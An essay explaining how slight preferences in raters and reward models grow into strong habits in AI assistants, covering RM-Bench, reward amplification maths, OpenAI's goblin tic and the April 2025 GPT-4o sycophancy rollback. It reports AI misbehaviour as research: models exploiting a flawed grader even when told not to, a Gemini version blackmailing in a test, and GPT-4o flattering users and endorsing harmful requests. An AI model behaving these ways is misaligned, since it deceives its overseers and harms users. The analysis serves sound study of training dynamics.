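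RM-Bench applies this idea to 1,327 questions in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each has a right and a wrong answer, and for most of them GPT-4o wrote both. Using one model avoids the problem of pairing answers from a large and a small model, whose habits can reveal which answer is supposed to be better. GPT-4o then produced a short version of each answer, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, which fall into three groups.

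| | Wrong and short | Wrong and detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right and short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right and detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right, detailed and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

A reward model can get the easy comparisons right by choosing the answer with the richer style, but in the hard ones that answer is always wrong. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three groups, so the gap between easy and hard measures how much it relies on style. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model scored the right answer higher.

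| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The 2024 Skywork model was the best overall in the original study, yet it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, scoring only 28.4 per cent in mathematics and 30.7 per cent in code. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the right answer is the plainer one. A high score on the hard comparisons alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model ignores style.

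Wang and colleagues trained the Gemma model on Skywork's older data, before they reweighted that data to reduce the bias. Its scores allow a rough estimate of how much a richer style raises an answer's reward. The estimate assumes that the right answer's lead, when the styles match, varies between pairs along a bell curve, and that a richer style adds a fixed bonus. A normal score of 70.6 per cent then gives an average lead of 0.54 standard deviations. The bonus is 0.61 standard deviations when calculated from the easy score and 0.73 from the hard score, so the richer style raised this model's reward more than being right did, on average. For the best Skywork V2 model, the same calculation gives a bonus of at most a fifth of the average lead.

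Strong reliance on style is therefore avoidable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes the improvement to a much larger and more carefully checked collection of preference data. The standard V2 model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages 92.8 per cent over the three groups. That is still a strong result, since a judging system built on the newer Qwen3.5 27B scores 91.5 in *Skill-RM* (2026). But RM-Bench has been public since 2024, and developers who choose between reward models by their RM-Bench scores will tend to pick ones that do well on these particular styles.

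The short answers are also summaries, so they leave out information as well as words. In the chat questions, they average 40 tokens, compared with 351 to 489 for the other versions. Some of the "style" bonus may therefore be a reward for useful detail. A reward model should still score a right answer above a wrong one, but RM-Bench measures something broader than formatting and padding.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's bias carries over to the assistant trained with it. They compared four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, and the assistants trained with them. The higher a reward model's hard score in chat, the less its assistant depended on length and formatting to win comparisons. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the trend is what one would expect if assistants learn their style from the reward.

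### Scoring every word

All these tests start with a feature that someone already suspects. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every token in their own vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

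Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest scores to words like "love", "felicity" and "wonder". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs, "Hitler" and words for violent crimes, while the Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code.

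The Llama model also scored "homosexuals" below every other token except one piece of code, and "blacks" was among the Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear unusually often in the offensive answers that raters reject, and that reward models therefore learn to penalize the names themselves. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, this is a serious example of a reward model penalizing a feature that merely accompanies bad answers.

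Some words, including "sonder" again and noncommittal answers such as "depends", scored well whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for positive words being more common, this effect was still statistically significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. A bonus for common words can't explain why assistants overuse rare ones like "delve".

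These scores are limited evidence about style, because reward models are trained on full-length answers, and a word that scores well alone may not raise the score of a paragraph that contains it. Christian and colleagues did find that the scores broadly agreed with 1.8 million votes from a website where people rank things and concepts from Wikipedia.

Reward models with similar scores on RewardBench ranked the tokens similarly. Even after the researchers allowed for this, models that shared a base model had slightly more similar rankings, which is the most important result for tracing a tic. This fits the way developers usually build a reward model, by training an existing language model further on preference data. The reward model keeps some of the language model's earlier associations, so it may favour a word that no rater favoured.

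## The mathematics of how a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Most of the rater preferences that researchers have measured are slight. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, raters chose the abstract with more of the suspected "AI words" only 52.4 per cent of the time. Yet assistants' habits can be very strong. GPT-6 Sol, for example, used "rather than" in all 200 papers it wrote. Training can strengthen a preference when the reward model learns from the raters' choices, and again when the policy learns from the reward model.

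### From the raters to the reward model

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed length, the easiest feature of style to measure, through both stages. For each of three open datasets, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train an assistant. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange data, the answer with more upvotes counted as the better one. In RLCD, a model had written both answers, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

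| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The first two rows are in different units, but a rough conversion is possible. If length and reward both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76 per cent of the time. The other two correlations give 69 and 73 per cent. So all three reward models favoured length more consistently than the data did, and the gap was largest for WebGPT, where the preference in the data was weakest.

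Some of this is inevitable, because a reward model applies even a slight preference consistently. But Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models relied on length because it was easy to learn. The models gave similar scores to the two answers in most training pairs. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer was usually the one preferred in the training data. When a model confidently scored the wrong answer higher, that answer was almost always the longer one.

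Removing pairs until long and short answers won equally often only partly solved the problem. It eliminated the correlation between length and reward in WebGPT and the Stack Exchange data, but the WebGPT reward model then agreed with raters only 52.6 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. In RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Reinforcement learning raised the reward of WebGPT answers almost entirely by making them longer. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained. They also trained an assistant with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, in place of the reward model. Language models simulating human judges preferred this assistant to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the assistant trained with the real reward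 model.

These results come from 7-billion-parameter models in 2023, and the best reward models have since improved a great deal, as Skywork's 2025 models did on RM-Bench. But the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025 still favoured length more than people did.

### From the reward model to the assistant

Even a reward model that passed on the raters' preferences exactly could produce an assistant with much stronger ones. This follows from what reinforcement learning usually tries to maximize, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

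average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model write it. Both averages are over the policy's own answers. The second average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets the weight of this penalty.

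The best possible policy can't gain by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. Adding probability to answer y changes the total at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β, so at the optimum this quantity must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the result for answer A by the result for answer B gets rid of Z:

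odds of A against B after training = odds before training × e^(d/β), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose A contains the "AI words", B doesn't, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. Raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment chose the text with these words 52.4 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.096. If β were 1, the policy would write A at the same rate. Below 1, the penalty is weaker and the policy writes A more often than raters chose it. A β of 0.05 multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.096/0.05), or about 6.8, and a β of 0.02 multiplies them by about 120. Singhal and colleagues mostly used 0.04, which gives a factor of 11.

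What this does to a habit depends on how common it was to begin with:

| Share of answers with the habit before training | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 1% | 6% | 55% |
| 10% | 43% | 93% |
| 50% | 87% | 99% |

A preference this slight could therefore, in principle, explain some real tics. Llama's assistant used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as its base model did, and a score difference of 0.096 would produce that increase if β were about 0.03. This calculation only checks whether the sizes are plausible. Participants in the experiment chose between texts with many such words and texts with few, so the preference for any single word was probably smaller. Supervised fine-tuning may also have caused part of the increase.

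Direct preference optimization skips the reward model but has the same problem. Its implied score comes from solving the same formula for r(y), so it has the same optimum.

The derivation applies to any preference, not just those about style. Prolific's odds ratios were 1.12 for flattery and 1.28 for effectiveness. A β of 0.05 raises them to the twentieth power, or about 10 and 140. Training amplifies the preference for effectiveness far more, which is somewhat reassuring, but an answer that is both effective and flattering still gets the highest reward.

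### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes an optimum that real training may never reach. Reinforcement learning strengthens only answers that the policy writes. If a developer trains on 1,600 questions with eight answers each, a habit found in one answer in a thousand turns up about 13 times, and a habit found in one in a million probably never does, though the optimum would raise both by the same factor. Habits that start out common therefore have an advantage, which the research group Geodesic counts among its "rich-get-richer dynamics".

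The calculation also assumes that the reward for the habit adds to the reward for everything else, and that it stays the same however often the habit appears. Neither is quite true. A second compliment in one answer presumably adds less reward than the first, and raters may turn against a word once they notice it, as they seem to have done with "nuanced". The value of β also means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and some developers rescale rewards during training.

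Singhal and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check of the formula, because they repeated the training with β at 0.12 instead of 0.04. If answer lengths follow a bell curve and reward rises steadily with length, tripling β should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, a larger reduction than predicted. On the Stack Exchange data it fell only from 54 to 47, though those answers were already close to the length limit. On RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula explains well why amplification is possible, but it poorly predicts how much a particular training run will produce.

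### When raters prefer what sounds familiar

The preferences discussed so far are for particular features, such as length. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a more general preference, typicality bias. Drawing on findings from cognitive psychology, they argue that people favour text that feels familiar, and that this bias causes mode collapse, in which an assistant keeps giving the same few answers to a question that has many good ones.

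To put this into the formula, let the starting model's own probabilities stand in for familiarity. The reward becomes

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y)

where r_true(y) is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, training raises the starting model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes the likely answers even more likely. For example, suppose the starting model chooses between two equally good metaphors for time, a river 60 per cent of the time and a thief 40 per cent. If α/β is 4, the power is 5, and the odds in favour of the river rise from 1.5 to 1.5^5, or 7.6. The assistant then chooses the river 88 per cent of the time.

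A tiny bias can produce this effect. With β at 0.05, α is 0.2, and the river's advantage in reward is 0.2 × ln 1.5, or 0.08. Raters with that bias would choose the river only 52 per cent of the time.

An answer can become dominant without starting with a majority. Suppose the starting model chooses the river 20 per cent of the time and eight other metaphors 10 per cent each. The river is twice as likely as any other metaphor before training and 2^5, or 32, times as likely afterwards, so its share rises from 20 to 80 per cent. This would fit the 80.5 per cent that Schaeffer and colleagues found, although people might favour the river too.

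But typicality bias is an unlikely explanation for "delve". It strengthens whatever choice is already most probable and weakens the rest, and "delves" was rare in every substitute for the training data that Juzek and Ward examined. The word's frequent use would require a reward bonus specific to it, or a source outside preference data. The reward formula also fails when answers differ in length. Every extra word lowers a text's probability, so simply rewarding probable text would strongly favor short answers, the opposite of what Singhal and colleagues found in their datasets. Familiarity therefore has to mean something like predictability per word, or apply only to answers of similar length.

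The abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the researchers verified the bias on preference datasets and showed that it "plays a central role in mode collapse". The existence of the bias is easier to accept, but testing for it requires holding quality constant. Clear and correct prose is often predictable too, so raters who simply wanted good answers would otherwise seem to want typical ones. The central role is harder to reconcile with the results for OLMo 3.1 32B, whose one-word answers moved towards other models' favourites mostly during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

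Zhang and colleagues also suggest a remedy, asking the assistant for several answers together with their probabilities. This assumes that post-training has hidden the starting model's variety without destroying it. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the remedy about as good as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse. With up to 50 answers per question, the original version of the prompt raised Llama 8B's coverage of the possible answers from 72.0 to 79.2 per cent but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged (68.1 and 68.6). Asking for a list seems to recover most of the lost variety, whatever caused the loss, so the remedy's success does little to show whether typicality bias is the cause.

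### How habits spread beyond the answers that earned them

A habit can also grow without earning any reward itself. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are correct, and the word "crucial" appears in 60 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The reward depends only on correctness, and training raises the share of correct answers to 80 per cent. The word's overall rate then goes from 50 per cent to

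0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes obey an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can identify from the text alone, it is

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. In the example, ω is 1.6 for correct answers and 0.4 for wrong ones. The covariance is 0.06, which matches the rise of 6 percentage points.

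This kind of growth has a limit, whereas growth from a direct bonus for the word does not. If training makes every answer correct and changes nothing else, "crucial" will appear in only 60 per cent of answers. A word that merely accompanies good answers can therefore become nearly universal only if nearly all good answers already contain it or the reward model begins to reward the word itself.

The main experiment by Soubki and colleagues tested a bias in the content of a model's answers. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They varied how often the training hints were right, then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model on 512 other problems. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every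 wrong hint. When 10 or 25 per cent were right, or when training included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

So a perfectly accurate reward produced a model that agreed with whatever it was told. The equation predicted the total change to within 0.033 of the measured value in every condition, but that isn't evidence for a theory, since the equation is true by definition. As Soubki and colleagues say, it accounts for past changes and can't forecast later ones. "Hitchhiking" also doesn't quite fit this case, because the trait was helping to earn the reward. Copying a hint that is right half the time is a good strategy for a model that can't do the arithmetic. The experiment is better understood as showing how agreement that is useful in training becomes harmful afterwards, which is what Bhattacharjee and colleagues feared from preference data in which most users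 are right.

The 512 test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show a trait spreading to other kinds of prompt. The formula for the optimum doesn't predict that either, because it applies to each prompt separately. If raters reward lists only in technical answers, the ideal policy writes lists only there. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes a list more likely in an answer about routers may also make one more likely in a letter of condolence.

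Which traits spread most may depend on how varied the training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training steps, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works everywhere has 1,000 chances to grow, however many kinds there are. A trick that works for only one kind has 100 chances if there are ten kinds, and only 10 if there are a hundred.

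*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a simplified mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that enough variety in training can make up for a strategy being rare at the start. Both works are about models that learn to seek reward for its own sake, a much more serious problem than a stylistic tic, but the reasoning should also apply to style. A compliment, a list of three or a confident tone can go into an answer on almost any subject, whereas a good habit such as checking the units is useful only in some. If the reward favours these stylistic habits even slightly on all subjects, varied training gives them more chances to be reinforced than almost any particular skill.

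### Why assistants might become alike

Developers who train on the same preference data, or use the same AI judge, will reward the same habits. The formula shows that this shared reward can make their assistants less alike unless it is strong enough. If two starting models use a certain phrase in 5 and 20 per cent of their answers, a bonus that multiplies the odds by 6.8 raises those rates to 26 and 63 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 15 points to 37. A factor of 120 raises the rates to 86 and 97 per cent, which are closer together than the starting rates.

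Typicality bias can also push assistants apart. If one starting model slightly prefers the river and another slightly prefers the thief, sharpening takes them to opposite extremes. Sharpening makes assistants alike only where their starting models already lean the same way, as they often do because they were trained on much the same web text. This could partly explain why assistants from different companies share clichés but still have many tics of their own.

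The most direct evidence of convergence comes from imitation. Sun and colleagues made Llama and Gemma models hard to tell apart by fine-tuning both on ChatGPT's conversations. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that behaviour can pass between models in the same way, even when developers try to filter it out. Working at Google DeepMind, they studied a version of Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They traced its confusion about dates, and its willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test, largely to the "teacher" model that had written its example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, while deleting the prompts did not. These behaviours aren't habits of style, but they suggest that a shared teacher can pass on more than the phrases a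 developer knows to look for. An assistant can also be its own teacher, in the kind of loop OpenAI describes in its account of the goblins.

The evidence about shared judges is less direct. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested AI judges from three companies and found that all of them favoured flattery, so even developers who use different judges may be rewarding the same thing. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for biases including a preference for confident answers over hedged ones, and a widely used judge with that bias could make many assistants overconfident. But finding a bias in a judge doesn't show that assistants trained with it develop the matching habit. A direct test would train two different base models with each of two judges and count the tics in all four assistants. If judges matter most, assistants with the same judge should resemble each other more than assistants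 with the same base model do.

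## Developers' own investigations of a habit and its cause

Developers can check how a reward affected a habit, while outsiders can only calculate what it might have done. Developers have the scores from training, the answers that earned them and logs of what ChatGPT or Claude later wrote to users. OpenAI has published accounts of two changes in how ChatGPT writes, a harmless increase in mentions of goblins and the sycophancy of a GPT-4o version that the company withdrew in April 2025.

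### From a complaint to a reward

OpenAI's goblin investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, increases that didn't seem alarming at the time. Most of the attention was on metaphors, such as calling a stubborn software bug a little goblin.

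The habit may be older than GPT-5.1. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o chat from November 2024, though one use of an ordinary word doesn't establish a habit.

When GPT-5.4 came out in early 2026, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT users could then choose a personality for the assistant. One of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called the model an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7 per cent of its goblins. Dividing the rate of goblins in Nerdy answers by the rate in all the others gives

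(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

On average, Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. OpenAI points out that a trend picked up from the internet should have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that a reward caused the habit. A prompt that asks for playful language could lead to mentions of goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

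OpenAI then examined the training itself. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words.

This is much better evidence than anyone could get from finished answers, because it uses the real reward and holds the task constant. But two answers to the same task can differ in other ways. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, but the reward could instead have favoured jokes in general, with goblins becoming more common only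 because they often appear in jokes. Replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in a few hundred answers and scoring them again would help show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published such a test. The 76.2 per cent is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the bonus was.

When OpenAI investigated further, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These other tics are a reason to suspect that training rewarded whimsical comparisons in general, since a bonus for the word "goblin" alone is unlikely to have led to more mentions of pigeons.

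The audit shows that training rewarded the tic, the second link in the argument from a tic to a bias, about as well as anyone has shown it for a commercial assistant. It doesn't establish the third link. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the Nerdy scores came from human raters, an AI judge or a rubric. Its account doesn't mention people giving feedback, although the computer scientist Christoph Riedl, in an article from Northeastern University (2026), reasonably assumes that the problem came from a late stage of training in which they do. It may be that no person ever preferred an answer because it mentioned a goblin.

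### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins appeared in other answers. To find out why, the company tracked how often the model used the creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers written with the prompt to those written without it.

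Equal proportional increases can still mean very different numbers of goblins. If Nerdy answers went from one goblin per 100 answers to four, and goblins were 78 times rarer in other answers, the other answers would have gone from one goblin per 7,800 answers to one per 1,950. Few users would notice that change in their own chats, but the extra goblins add up because the other answers make up 97.5 per cent of the total.

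We would expect the rates to rise together if the reward had changed something that the model uses for both kinds of answer. They could also have risen together because of a common cause, such as a second reward that favoured colourful metaphors everywhere. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward could rule this out, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. The transfer is therefore a plausible inference from the measured rates.

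OpenAI also describes a second route, through the training data. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the fine-tuned model will learn the habit from them, and its own answers may become examples in turn. This loop could make a habit grow much faster than a single round of training would. For example, if the reward tripled the rate of goblins in each generation of models, and each generation started where the last one finished, the rate after three generations would be 27 times the original, compared with three times if every generation started from clean data. A real loop would be weaker because only some of the training data comes from earlier models.

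The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but the search doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would have mentioned goblins without those examples. OpenAI claims only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic that an earlier reward has encouraged.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues used small open models to study when such a habit spreads (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026). They gave a model the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always mention a goblin, then had it answer 10,000 ordinary requests. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then fine-tuned other models on these answers, each under a different system prompt, and counted how often each model mentioned goblins under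 its training prompt and under others.

When the researchers fine-tuned the model on goblins under a persona prompt, such as one that tells it to be an angel, it mentioned goblins mostly under that persona. This changed when they first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three personas.

| Training on goblin answers | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
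|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Under the persona prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| With no system prompt, then under the persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Only part of the 68.0 per cent in the last row came from the second round of training, because the first round had already brought the figure to 46.4 per cent. The second round still added about 22 points under other prompts, whereas the same training on a fresh model produced only 0.4 per cent.

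The 0.4 per cent can be consistent with OpenAI's account of transfer, because a habit can remain rare outside one persona even after a proportional increase there. Zhao and colleagues compared percentages of answers, while OpenAI compared proportional increases. Goblins were about 160 times as common under the persona prompt as elsewhere (63.8 against 0.4 per cent), and in ChatGPT they were 78 times as common in Nerdy answers.

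The experiment also makes the loop more plausible. If OpenAI's fine-tuning data included goblin answers without the Nerdy prompt attached, training on them would resemble the first round of the experiment, and the effects of later rewards for the Nerdy personality would spread more easily. That the data included such answers remains a conjecture. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, and every example contained a goblin, a far higher proportion than any real dataset would have.

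Reinforcement learning can spread a behaviour without any such preparation. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for solving programming problems, using a grader with a flaw it could exploit and a prompt that called it an expert Python programmer. The model learned to cheat in 49.8 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but it also cheated in 41.8 per cent with no system prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that told it not to. The researchers think that a behaviour spreads further when the training prompt resembles the model's default state. To test this, they compared the model's internal activations under each of 15 prompts with its activations under no prompt. The behaviour spread less when the difference was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. A prompt about Python programming is presumably closer to an assistant's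 usual manner than one about a playful, nerdy mentor, so the behaviour may have spread less in OpenAI's case.

The best evidence that the goblin habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality comes from GPT-5.5. After OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 used creature words less often, mainly because the personality's prompt was gone. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had begun training before anyone found the cause, used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT. The prompt can't explain that, so the habit must have become part of the model's default style, through the reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

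### The repair

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. For Codex, the company added an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on his blog on 28 April, a day before OpenAI explained it.

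*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, criticizes this repair as weak, describing it as "asking the model nicely not to do it". (The title refers to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can into paperclips.) The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back, and they wouldn't need it if the habit were gone.

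The essay is less fair about later models, since OpenAI also removed the reward. But filtering out creature words may also be superficial. If the reward favoured whimsy in general, examples with other whimsical comparisons would pass through the filter, and a later model might overuse those instead. OpenAI published its account in April, before it had trained these later models, so the account couldn't show whether the fix had worked in them.

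The essay's other argument matters more for detecting hidden biases. OpenAI caught this habit because it involved a few nouns that anyone can search for. The essay argues that most unintended effects of a reward would be harder to see, such as a shift in formatting or in how confident the answers sound, and that these are probably much more common than the visible ones. Nobody has counted them, so this is a guess, but it's a reasonable one because a word search can't detect that a model has become slightly overconfident.

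OpenAI's investigation is an example of this difficulty. The company began it because users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, but ended up explaining the goblins and didn't return to the overfamiliarity, which is closer to sycophancy and harder to count.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with ChatGPT's manner. On 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, it rolled out a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and supported them when it should have questioned them. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it as endorsing harmful statements.

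*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". One reply can't show that the update caused this, since the user asked for affirmations and an earlier version might also have supplied them. But the harm here can't be separated from the encouraging tone, because encouragement is most of the reply's content and would be hard to express neutrally.

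On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, was more specific about the rewards. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

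A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.5. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the net effect of flattery is

0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

Training now favours flattery instead of suppressing it, although both signals score it as they did before. The bonus for flattery is tiny, but training can amplify it. Testing each signal alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it depends on how the signals are weighted.

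OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it's less certain than the goblin diagnosis. The company didn't publish a comparison of the rewards for flattering and plain answers to the same request, or results from a version trained without the thumbs signal. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* notes that the update combined many changes, possibly including a new system prompt. Restoring the old model reversed all of them, so the improvement afterwards is good evidence that the update as a whole increased sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the thumbs signal was responsible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the restored version from March also had problems with sycophancy, so a signal added in April can't be the whole explanation.

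### What the testers noticed and the tests missed

Before releasing a model, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to it and judge how it behaves, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the new GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. On this account, the change of style that testers noticed first was a warning about substance, and the company failed to follow it up.

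Employees gave a somewhat different account to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they're right, the testers had already identified the problem and didn't just feel that the style was off, so the episode is weaker evidence that tone can reveal a problem nobody has identified yet. In both accounts, people who paid attention to tone noticed something that the measurements didn't detect.

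OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour discourage it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process.

It also tried the new version on a small share of users, who liked it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers and how much people used ChatGPT. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them, so this check could miss much the same problems as the new reward. Four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to return daily to HH. The trial couldn't show whether the answers people enjoyed were good for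 them.

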